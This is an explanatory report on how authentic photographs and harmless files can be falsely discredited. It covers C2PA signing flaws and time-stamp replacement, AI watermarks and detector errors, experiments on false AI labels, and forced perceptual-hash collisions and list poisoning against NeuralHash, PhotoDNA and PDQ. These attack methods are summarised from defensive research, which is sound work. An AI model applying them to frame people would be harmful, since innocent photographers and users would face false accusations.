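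Horshack then got a camera to sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. A trust list can't prevent this kind of forgery, because the camera, the key and the certificate were all genuine. The camera had signed image data without verifying where it came from.

This was a researcher's demonstration, and the flaw mainly helps people pass off fakes as real. But someone can also use a fake to frame the person it shows. An AI image of a named person committing a crime would be more damaging with a valid camera signature.

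The forgeries were hard to stop. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that the suspension only kept new users from installing certificates. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, declaring them no longer trustworthy. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

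According to Golaszewski and colleagues, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, they checked the signed AI image with two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. To check a certificate, a validator has to ask an online service about it, which can reveal what somebody is looking at. Validators could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it locally, but C2PA forbids this. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the forbidden method would protect privacy much better, and that no validator can meet the standard's security goals without checking for revocation.

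### What revocation does to honest photographers

Nikon revoked the certificates of honest photographers as well as those of anyone who had exploited the flaw. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon was keeping the service paused while it worked on a fix. Photographers who used the system had to wait, and the pictures they had already signed depended on revoked certificates.

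Time stamps are meant to protect such pictures. When a camera or program signs a file, it can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that returns a signed statement of the time. A validator can then confirm that the signature predates the revocation. The standard also lets a certificate authority limit a revocation to signatures made after a certain date.

This works well if a thief steals a key on a known day, because everything signed earlier can still be trusted. Nikon's flaw was present in the first version of the feature, so there was no early period when its signatures could be trusted. The table shows how different kinds of validator would treat two pictures signed before the revocation.

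| How the validator treats revocation | Honest photo | Forgery made with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Checks it, but accepts earlier time stamps | Accepted if time-stamped | Accepted if time-stamped |
| Rejects everything signed with the certificate | Rejected | Rejected |

None of these rules separates the honest photo from the forgery, because the camera signed both in the same way. The honest photographer has to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as the raw file, other frames from the same shoot or a witness. When photographers share a certificate, they all lose it if the maker revokes it over one stolen key. Giving each camera its own certificate would avoid this, but it doesn't help much when every camera has the same flaw.

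Golaszewski and colleagues analysed the protocol mathematically and found that a time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed record refers back to the time stamp. Someone can therefore replace the time stamp without the validator detecting the change. A false date could make a photograph look older or newer than it is. It could also discredit an honest photographer by making a picture signed before a revocation appear to have been signed afterwards.

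Signed images can also fail validation without any attacker, because certificates expire. An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A reliable time stamp should prevent this. Google's Pixel 10 creates its time stamps on the phone, so that photographs can still be verified after the certificate expires, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025).

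### Details outside the signature's protection

C2PA lets signers exclude parts of a file from the hash so that people can, for example, remove a photograph's location later for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the location in an excluded part. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed it, a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning.

This could help someone pass off a real picture as evidence of an event elsewhere. It could also harm an innocent photographer by making a real picture look misdescribed or by suggesting that the photographer was somewhere they had never been. Golaszewski and colleagues propose adding signatures when someone removes private details, instead of leaving those details unprotected. They report that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their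 concerns.

### Records lost or replaced on the way

Signed records are easy to lose. C2PA states that its standard does not prevent someone from removing a record completely. A screenshot does not include the record, and some social media sites discard it during upload. According to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026), as of April 2026, pictures on Instagram and X reached viewers without a verifiable record even if the photographer had signed them in the camera.

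Removing these records and tags mostly helps people who want to hide that AI made a picture, but it can also harm honest photographers indirectly. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that the absence of a record can count against a picture. As signed records become common, a real photograph that has lost its record may look suspicious. Young and colleagues raise the same concern about people who document human rights abuses without access to tools that create signed records.

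An attacker can also discredit a real photograph without forging a signature, by removing its record and attaching a new one. If the attacker has an AI tool make a trivial edit to the photograph, the tool may sign an accurate record of the edit. Young and colleagues write that a well-designed validator would then show the original picture and the edited area, but a crude one might show only that AI was involved.

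The photographer's best defence is the original file with its signed record intact. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could store their records in a shared database, where anyone who doubts a picture could find the earlier record. No such system existed when they wrote.

### Linking the record to a watermark

A watermark can help recover a lost record. The provider stores a copy of the record and hides a reference number in the picture's pixels. If someone strips the record from the file, a validator can read the number and look up the copy. C2PA has included a standard way to do this since version 2.2, according to *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, an account by a company that sells C2PA certificates.

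Linking a watermark to a signed record can also protect people against forged watermarks, if validators use the link strictly. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that stay similar when a picture changes slightly). They rated 20 as high confidence, and in all of those the file's hash matched the hash in a signed record. If a forger copies a watermark onto a real photograph, the number in the watermark leads to a record for a different file, and the hashes don't match. They recommend that validators generally not show uncertain results like this to the public.

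The drawback is that the hash has to match exactly. Nemecek and colleagues note that recompressing a picture or converting it to another format breaks the match, even when the picture looks the same. Many copies on social media would therefore fail the strict test, and a platform that wants to label them would have to rely on the watermark alone, which can be forged.

Nemecek and colleagues propose a looser check that compares the record's claims with the watermark. If a valid record doesn't mention AI but the image carries an AI watermark, their system labels the image an "authenticated fake". It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The watermark detector required 192 of 256 bits to match, eight standard deviations above chance, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely.

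But all the watermarks in these tests were genuine. A real photograph with a forged watermark and a valid editing record would produce the same contradiction, and the system would wrongly call it a fake. The contradiction is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which signal is false. The photographer's original could settle the question, because adding a watermark changes the pixels, so the altered copy no longer matches the camera's signed record.

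## Real photographs marked or called AI-generated

Anyone who wants to discredit a real photograph can often use an AI editor instead of forging a watermark. The editor adds a genuine watermark after even a small edit, and when a detector correctly finds it, people may conclude that the photograph is fake.

A watermark check shows whether a particular company's AI tool has processed a file. People who run the check usually want to know whether the scene in the picture happened, which the watermark alone can't show. The wording of the result can hide this difference. In an exchange reproduced in The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), Google's Gemini chatbot reported that "all or part" of an image was likely "generated or modified with Google AI". That description would fit both an invented battle scene and a holiday snapshot with one number plate blurred using Google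 AI.

### The pilot in Kuwait

In March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, a sharp, detailed photograph of a US pilot in Kuwait spread online, and some media outlets published it. It showed the pilot kneeling in front of a local man just after parachuting from a jet. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to their account in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

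The picture had a watermark and missing fingers, so many people would have dismissed it as an invention. But AFP found a video of the same scene that had been circulating since 2 March. Satellite imagery confirmed the location, and the scene fitted reports from that day that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. AFP also found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram, which matched the sharp version except that it was blurry and lacked the detail in the pilot's face. Verification tools classified this copy as real.

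Somebody most likely used a Google AI tool to sharpen a real photograph, and the tool added details that the camera had not recorded. AFP doesn't identify the person or suggest a motive, and people often sharpen blurry pictures just to see them better. But the result was the same as if someone had tried to discredit the photograph. The version that spread widely had a genuine AI watermark and a visible AI error, so people needed other evidence to show that the scene was real.

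Two more pictures in AFP's account show why platforms can't simply ignore light edits. One showed a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq after Iranian strikes. It also carried a SynthID watermark and was based on a real picture, but the original showed a far smaller fire. The other came from a genuine video of federal immigration agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. Pretti was holding a phone, but after someone enhanced a grainy frame with AI, some social media users wrongly saw a weapon in his hand.

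In the Pretti case, the edit itself harmed an innocent person, and a clear AI label would have helped him. If a platform stopped labelling enhanced photographs to protect photographers, it would also remove the warning from pictures like the one in the Pretti case. Platforms can't use a watermark to distinguish these cases, because it carries no information about how much an edit changed a picture's meaning.

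### Ro Khanna's two versions

Ro Khanna's football photograph is a simpler case because Khanna still had a version without the AI edit. A community note on X called the photograph AI-generated in November 2026. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture Khanna posted on 28 November, in which private family photos were blurred with AI. The tool found no watermark in the version he posted the next day, in which the family photos were blocked out instead. Hive's detector, which judges pictures by their appearance, also rated the second version as unlikely to be AI-generated.

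Finding no SynthID mark in the second version would have proved little by itself, since a picture from another company's AI tool might not carry one either. The result was convincing because the two versions showed the same room at the same moment. Someone who had kept only the edited file could not have made this comparison, nor could someone who found an edited copy of another person's photograph and had no access to the original.

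Khanna also wrote in the reply, "And yes the vent is really like that." Apparently, people had been searching the room for AI mistakes and picked out an odd-looking vent. Once a detector has flagged a picture, ordinary oddities start to look like further evidence that it is AI-generated.

Khanna gave the reason for the edit only after the accusation. An explanation beside the label might have worked better. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when they were told the purpose was to protect someone's privacy than when they were given a cost-saving explanation or a plain notice. Those images were entirely AI-generated, so the result may not apply to a real photograph with a few blurred details.

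### Labels that platforms add automatically

Someone had to check Khanna's photograph before anyone could misread the result, but platforms that label pictures automatically can cause the same misunderstanding on a much larger scale. Meta automatically labelled pictures "Made with AI" in 2024. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) recounts how users complained that the company had wrongly flagged their pictures, and Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info".

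The new wording is more accurate because it no longer states that AI made the picture. It is also vaguer, and viewers who don't look further still have to guess what AI did.

A photograph can get such a label even if the photographer never opens an AI editor. Modern phones combine several exposures, reduce noise, sharpen edges and sometimes reconstruct detail, and some of this processing uses AI. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* ("When you photograph reality and the social network sees AI") gives the example of Google's Pixel phones. When someone uploads an ordinary Pixel photograph to X, the platform may label it as created with the help of AI.

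Vít imagines a person who photographs a concert in poor light, posts the picture and wakes up to find it labelled "AI info". One commenter complains that nobody can recognise reality any more, and another asks whether the picture still counts as a photograph. The photographer can explain what the phone did, but the explanation will always be longer than the label and requires technical knowledge that most phone owners don't have.

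### Errors by the detector

In other cases, the detector reported a mark that was probably never there, as seems to have happened with the five politicians' images that Google's tool flagged in October 2026. Full Fact calls them "apparently real", since a colleague or a phone might have applied an AI edit without the knowledge of the people who posted them. But Google's update to the tool suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault.

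The cause is clearer in an error that Lead Stories found in Gemini. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes a test with an AI-generated picture of a robot, a real photograph of a fact-checker and a short video of each. In each of four separate chats, Schenk uploaded one item, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with an item of the opposite kind. Gemini repeated its first answer every time, so it reported a watermark in a real photograph if the user had checked an AI picture first.

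This error could easily have misled a careful fact-checker. Anyone who checked several suspicious pictures in one chat would have got the first picture's result for all of them, and a screenshot of the last answer would have looked like sound evidence. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

The Intercept's case, from January 2026, differs because the picture really was doctored. The White House posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the White House version, and The Intercept published an article based on that result. When the reporters checked again, Gemini called the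 image "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID. On the third attempt, it reported that SynthID had found no Google AI.

Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the discrepancy. The reporters had other evidence of the manipulation, and the White House didn't deny it, but they couldn't tell whether the first check had found a mark that wasn't there or the third had missed one that was. An innocent photographer would face the same difficulty. Even if a second check came back clean, an accuser could keep showing people a screenshot of the first result.

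#### Detectors that judge by appearance

Many people also use detectors that look for visual traces of AI instead of a watermark. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of these detectors on 15 real pictures related to the Iran war, from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press. They also made two AI-edited versions of each picture. For the light edit, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the picture's meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike.

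The table shows the percentage of pictures that each tool classified as AI-generated.

| Detector | Real pictures | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40 | 93 | 80 |
| ZeroGPT | 20 | 80 | 93 |
| AI or Not | 7 | 87 | 100 |
| Hive | 0 | 27 | 60 or 73 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 27 | 33 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because the article gives it as both nine pictures out of 15, which is 60 percent, and 73 percent. The other figures are rough too, because each column covers only 15 pictures. A detector that flags none of 15 real pictures could still have a false positive rate of up to about 22 percent.

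The two tools that passed every real picture also missed more heavy edits than the others did. AI or Not did well on both real pictures and heavy edits, but it also flagged nearly all the light edits, so a user would get the same result for a brightened photograph as for one with an invented missile strike. The tools' makers also disagree about what their tools should detect. Sightengine's founder told Blachez and colleagues that its basic model is meant to detect fully generated or heavily edited images, while ScamAI's co-founder said that its model counts any AI filter as manipulation.

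At least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures, so people who have already decided whether a picture is real can often find a tool that agrees with them. A hostile user who tried all five could have found an "AI-generated" verdict for at least 40 percent of the 15 real pictures, because ScamAI alone flagged six of them.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

The audit by Blachez and colleagues also describes how people used a detector's result to discredit a real video. During the war, false claims spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Netanyahu posted a video from a café to disprove them. Users then circulated the video with a result from Hive's detector, which rated it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, and some claimed this proved Netanyahu was dead. Comparison with other images and videos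 of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly and misled the detector.

Blachez and colleagues present this as an example of "bad actors" exploiting detection tools. Some users probably believed the result they shared, so it is hard to tell deliberate deception from honest error. Either way, nobody had to alter the video, because anyone who uploaded it to the detector could get the wrong result.

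The liar's dividend usually benefits the person the evidence incriminates, but Netanyahu's video supported the person it showed, and opponents benefited from calling it fake. An innocent person can lose their defence the same way if they release a real recording to disprove a false accusation and a single wrong detector result gives their accusers a reason to ignore it.

Calling a real photograph AI-generated becomes easier as people learn how good fakes have become. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) cites earlier research in which people who had learned about deepfake videos were more likely to think any video was fake, including real ones. Speaking to AFP about enhanced war pictures, the AI researcher Evangelos Kanoulas said that people "start doubting authentic images as well".

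The marks and errors in these cases came from ordinary editing, automatic processing or faulty detection. None is a proven example of someone secretly putting a genuine AI mark on another person's photograph to discredit it. Such an attack would take little effort but would be hard to recognise, because an image like the Kuwait photograph would look the same whether the person who sharpened it meant to help or to harm.

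### Accusations without any mark

People can call an artist's painting, a student's essay or a politician's photograph of a crowd AI-made without any evidence from a watermark or detector, just because something about it seems wrong to them. The accused person then has to prove how the work was made, which is difficult without drafts, raw files or witnesses.

Calling a real photograph AI-generated can do damage even when nobody can see anything wrong with it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated art and poetry lower when they learned that a machine had made it, although they could identify the maker only about as often as by guessing. The lower ratings therefore came largely from what people had heard about the work.

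The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb host profiles. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust in the host when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, but did not measurably reduce it when they thought all the profiles came from the same kind of author. This suggests that false accusations do the most harm where people expect both real and AI content, as they now do on most social media.

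### What a false label does to belief

Altay and Gilardi measured the effect of false AI labels. In their first experiment, in 2023, they showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false. For each story, a participant saw either the original headline or a version written by ChatGPT. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, either how accurate a headline was or how willing they would be to share it. One group saw false AI labels on half of the human-written headlines.

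The table shows how much labels lowered these ratings. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Label and comparison | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| False AI label, compared with unlabelled human headlines in the same group | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) |
| False AI label, compared with a group that saw no labels | −0.18 (−0.31 to −0.06) |
| False AI label, compared with a group that saw only correct AI labels | −0.20 (−0.33 to −0.08) |
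| "False" label on false headlines, compared with a group that saw no labels | −0.56 (−0.70 to −0.42) |

Wrongly labeling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on average, and participants' willingness to share them by 3.6 points. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, though it tended to be somewhat stronger for true ones. AI labels in general had about a third of the effect of labeling a headline false, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false".

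A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested why. The label had no measurable effect on participants who were told that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. Those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything became about as sceptical as people given no explanation. Altay and Gilardi concluded that without an explanation, people assume AI did all the work.

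Khanna's photograph fits this pattern, because readers of the community note learned that AI was involved before they learned how little it had done. But readers can check a headline's claim against other reports, whereas a photograph may be the main evidence that something happened.

#### Experiments with photographs

To test labels on pictures, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in April 2025, half from the United States and half from the European Union, to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. There were six posts for each combination of real or AI-generated picture and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw some incorrect labels. In the third group, two of the six posts with real photographs and true claims carried the label "AI-Generated".

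The first comparison was between the group without labels and the two groups with them.

| Picture | Claim | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected the claim |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people correctly believed the claim |
| Real | False | Fewer people correctly rejected the claim |
| Real | True | No significant change |

Participants seemed to use the labels as a guide to truth. They trusted claims less when the picture had a label, even if the claim was true, and they trusted false claims more when a real picture had no label. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a measure where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. Altay and Gilardi did not find this increased trust in unlabelled items in their experiments with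 headlines.

For an innocent photographer, the most important comparison is between the groups with correct and incorrect labels. For true claims with real photographs, the difference was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.18). This is weak evidence that false labels are harmless, because only two of the six photographs had one. If a false label made 6 percent of viewers stop believing a post, the average across all six posts would fall by only 2 percentage points. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that the small number of falsely labeled posts may explain the result.

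When AI-generated pictures illustrated true claims, labels clearly reduced belief in those claims. Viewers can't see whether a label is correct, so a false label on a real photograph would probably have a similar effect. The effect would probably also be small. When an AI picture illustrated a false claim, 84.9 percent of participants rejected the claim with a label and 82.1 percent without one.

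The same study suggests that being right does little to help a photographer who protests against a false label. Afterwards, 52.8 percent of the group with false labels thought that some real pictures had been wrongly labelled, compared with 48.9 percent of the group in which every label was correct. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion, but people's answers had little to do with whether the labels were wrong.

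#### How far the results carry over

Both of these studies recruited from an online panel, whose members may react differently from the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) therefore used a probability sample of British adults, which is more representative. Half saw a text with an AI label, and the rest saw it without one. The label again lowered perceived accuracy, but its broader effects were limited.

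Labels seem to matter less when people are judging an argument. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author, and most participants believed the label. Readers can judge an argument for paying student athletes on its merits whoever wrote it, but a photograph of a downed pilot is useful as evidence only if a camera recorded the scene. These results therefore offer little reassurance to photographers whose real pictures are labeled AI-generated.

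A deliberately false accusation would probably do more damage if it called a photograph "fake" rather than "AI-generated". Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously applied misinformation labels made authentic content less credible. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, a "False" label had about three times the effect of an AI label. Much of the harm may therefore come from people who see a genuine AI mark on a photograph and tell others it proves the photograph is fake.

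The experiments also measured only how strangers rated posts they saw for a few moments. An average shift of 2 or 3 percentage points would be hard to notice in public opinion. But a newspaper's picture desk makes a yes-or-no decision, and if it rejects any picture with an AI mark, one positive result keeps a photograph of a real event out of the paper.

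## Lists of known illegal or malicious files

Many online services compare users' pictures with lists of known child sexual abuse material, and antivirus programs check files against lists of malicious software. A false match with a list of illegal images can lead a service to close a person's accounts and the police to investigate them.

Image-matching services usually store only short codes computed from illegal pictures, because possessing the pictures is a crime in many countries. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is allowed to keep the originals and supplies the codes.

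Someone can misuse such a list against an innocent person in two ways. They can alter a harmless file until it matches an entry, or get a harmless file's code added to the list.

### How a perceptual hash works

Services recognise known illegal pictures with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone changes a picture slightly, such as by resizing or compressing it. The hash in a signed record doesn't work for this because it changes if even one pixel changes. Common perceptual hashes are Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ.

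Apple announced its own version, NeuralHash, in August 2021. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac and described how it works:

1. The software resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A neural network reduces the picture to 128 numbers that describe its visual features.
3. The software combines these numbers in 96 different ways and records whether each result is positive or negative. This gives a code of 96 bits.

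The 128 numbers act as the coordinates of a point, and each bit records which side of a dividing wall the point is on. Similar pictures have nearby points, which fall on the same side of most or all of the walls.

The software compares two pictures by counting how many bits differ between their codes. Apple planned to treat only identical codes as a match, while PhotoDNA also accepts codes that are close enough. A looser threshold catches more altered copies of illegal pictures, but it also matches more unrelated pictures.

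Unrelated pictures sometimes match even when the codes have to be identical. Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photographs with codes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. NeuralHash has 2⁹⁶ possible codes, or about 8 × 10²⁸. If it assigned them at random, comparing 100 million photographs with a list of a million entries would almost certainly produce no match. The codes aren't random, because pictures with similar shapes and layouts tend to get similar codes.

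Accidental matches also depend on the settings. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tested a way to stop people from disguising illegal pictures and checked whether it made unrelated pictures match. The rate of these false matches was at or near zero for most of the hashes, with or without the defence. One version of the PDQ hash had a rate of 100 percent in the tested configuration even before the defence was added, which would make it useless for identifying pictures.

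### Forcing a match

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes so that they can recognise altered copies of a picture, but this also helps attackers. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, explains that an attacker can make small changes to a picture to move its hash gradually towards a chosen target. With an ordinary hash, any change scrambles the whole hash, so the attacker can't tell whether they are getting closer.

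*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that anonymous programmers forced several matches within 48 hours after NeuralHash's code was published. Researchers then measured how often such attacks work, using ordinary pictures in place of illegal ones. All the results in the table are laboratory demonstrations.

*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried a single method on four hashes.

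| Study | Hash | Pictures altered | What counted as a match | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | 10,000 | identical codes | 91% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 30 | distance below 1,800 | 57%, or 90% with the best variant |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | 30 | fewer than 90 of 256 bits differ | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 50 | distance below 3,855 | 100% |
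| Zhang and colleagues | PDQ | 50 | fewer than 92 of 256 bits differ | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | pHash | 50 | fewer than 12 of 64 bits differ | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash | 50 | fewer than 17 of 96 bits differ | 92–98% |

The two NeuralHash results are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues accepted codes that differed by up to 16 bits, which Apple's system would have rejected. Struppek and colleagues required identical codes, so their 91 percent result is more relevant to Apple's plan. But for each picture, they chose the closest target from a list of 20,580, so an attacker who knew only a few entries on a real list would find this harder.

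The main advance in the 2025 work was speed. Zhang and colleagues needed about half an hour on an ordinary computer processor for each PhotoDNA attack, compared with about four hours on a graphics card for Prokos and colleagues. The newer attacks succeeded every time at the same threshold of 1,800, but they changed the pictures more than twice as much, measured pixel by pixel.

Visible damage matters because the attack works only if the victim keeps the picture. Most of the pictures altered by Struppek and colleagues had patches of colour, some conspicuous and many hard to notice. Prokos and colleagues could even make PDQ codes match exactly, but only by adding a lot of visual noise. A stricter threshold therefore gives some protection by making forced matches look worse.

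The attacker also needs to know the code of at least one file on the list. Services and child-protection organisations keep the lists secret, but Rescorla notes that anyone who has a listed picture and knows the hashing method can compute its code.

### Why Apple wanted 30 matches

Apple planned to check pictures against a list of known illegal images as people uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Apple's servers would have been able to decrypt information about the matching pictures only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches.

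Apple chose this number to make accidental accusations extremely rare. It assumed one false match per million photographs, about 33 times the rate in its own test. If false matches occur independently and a photo library is expected to contain *λ* of them, the chance of at least 30 is:

P(at least 30) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, added up for k = 30, 31, 32, …

Someone with five million photographs would get five false matches on average. The chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion, well below Apple's limit of one in a trillion per account.

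The independence assumption is doubtful for some photo libraries, because photographs taken in quick succession have similar codes. If one matches by accident, several others might too. The threshold still gives very strong protection against ordinary mistakes.

The threshold of 30 matches gives much less protection against an attacker than against accidental matches, because an attacker can create matching pictures deliberately. At the success rate Struppek and colleagues measured, about 33 attempts would produce 30 matching pictures. Raising the threshold to 60 would make an accident far less likely but would only double the attacker's work. The attacker would still have to get the victim to save and upload that many pictures.

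#### The second hash and human review

Apple planned two further checks for accounts that passed the threshold. Its servers would first compare low-resolution copies of the matching pictures with the list again, using a different, secret hash. Apple included this check to reject pictures that someone had altered to force a match.

The second hash helps only if pictures that wrongly match under NeuralHash are unlikely to also match under the second hash. Rescorla could not tell whether this was true and suggested that Apple publish figures on the overlap. Abelson and colleagues cite research in which a change that defeated one perceptual hash often defeated others. But that research was about hiding illegal pictures from detection, and forcing a match with a particular entry should be harder when the attacker can't inspect the hash.

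Apple employees would then look at the low-resolution copies. They would close the account and report its owner to NCMEC only if they saw child sexual abuse material, so they would dismiss a forced match on a picture of a dog. Rescorla thought human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police but would work poorly if reviewers had to examine a huge number of pictures. An attacker could cause this by spreading matching pictures widely.

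A review that prevents a false accusation can still reduce the owner's privacy when the pictures are encrypted. Prokos and colleagues point out that a service that already has access to users' pictures can check a false match without learning anything new. An end-to-end encrypted service normally can't see what its users store or send, but a match may give the company access to a private picture.

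None of these checks helps if an attacker sends the victim real illegal pictures. According to Abelson and colleagues, people already do this to journalists and then report them to the authorities. The match is then correct, and investigators have to find out how the victim got the pictures.

### Getting a harmless file onto the list

Apple couldn't inspect the pictures behind NCMEC's codes, so it assumed that some codes might be wrong, either by mistake or because someone had coerced the organisation. It planned to use only codes that at least two child-protection organisations in different countries had submitted independently. If a government had pressured its own country's organisation into adding a protest photograph, Apple would therefore not have used the photograph's code unless another country's organisation had submitted it too.

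Young and colleagues describe an attacker who instead alters a picture before it enters the database, so that its hash matches that of another, targeted picture. In Abelson and colleagues' version, the attacker alters an illegal picture until its hash matches that of, for example, a photograph of a political rival. A reviewer sees a picture that belongs on the list and approves it. The unaltered photograph of the rival then matches the list.

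This is worse for the victim than an ordinary forced match because every existing copy of the photograph becomes suspect. Human reviewers would still catch the error, since they would see a harmless photograph. The danger is greatest where software deletes files or closes accounts automatically.

#### The accusation against Kaspersky

Antivirus companies have faced a similar problem. They share information about malicious files, and a company that copies another's verdict without checking it also copies any mistake. If a file wrongly marked as malicious belongs to an important program, the antivirus software may delete it and damage customers' computers.

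In Menn (2015), *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters report published in August 2015, two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab alleged that for more than a decade it had tricked competitors' software into treating harmless files as malicious. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. According to the version carried by iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the former employees said that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals that he believed were copying its work.

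Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The company described the two anonymous sources as disgruntled.

The evidence that someone was attacking antivirus companies in this way is stronger than the evidence that Kaspersky was responsible. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that AVG, Microsoft and others had noticed a campaign to cause false positives before the Reuters story, but had never named a culprit. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, later told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose rivals that blindly accepted shared information. Such experiments can look much like sabotage from outside, so this account doesn't settle what Kaspersky intended.

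The most direct defence is for each company to examine a file independently before adding it to its list. This is slower than copying another company's verdict, but it stops one company's error from spreading automatically to the others. Counting how many companies flag a file isn't a substitute, because ten matching verdicts may all come from the same mistake.

### Checking a list that has to stay secret

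The public can't directly inspect a list of known child abuse images. Publishing the pictures would be illegal and would harm the children in them, and publishing the codes used to identify the pictures would help people evade detection or make other files match. Abelson and colleagues argue that this secrecy is incompatible with accountability, because users can't tell whether a government has added other material to the list.

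Apple proposed publishing a short code computed from the whole encrypted list, which users could compare with the code on their own devices. A difference would show that someone had received a special list. Independent auditors could also confirm that Apple had included only entries submitted by both organisations. Neither check would prove that the entries came from illegal pictures.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, propose stronger checks for systems that compare pictures with a secret list. Their cryptographic methods offer three kinds of assurance:

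- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and users can verify that the service is using the list those groups approved.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list without revealing what is on it.
- Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures and revealed it to the service.

The second kind is especially useful against poisoning. If people suspect that a government wants to track a well-known protest photograph, the service can prove that the photograph's code is not on the list. This would also expose an illegal picture altered to have the same code, because the proof concerns the code rather than the picture.

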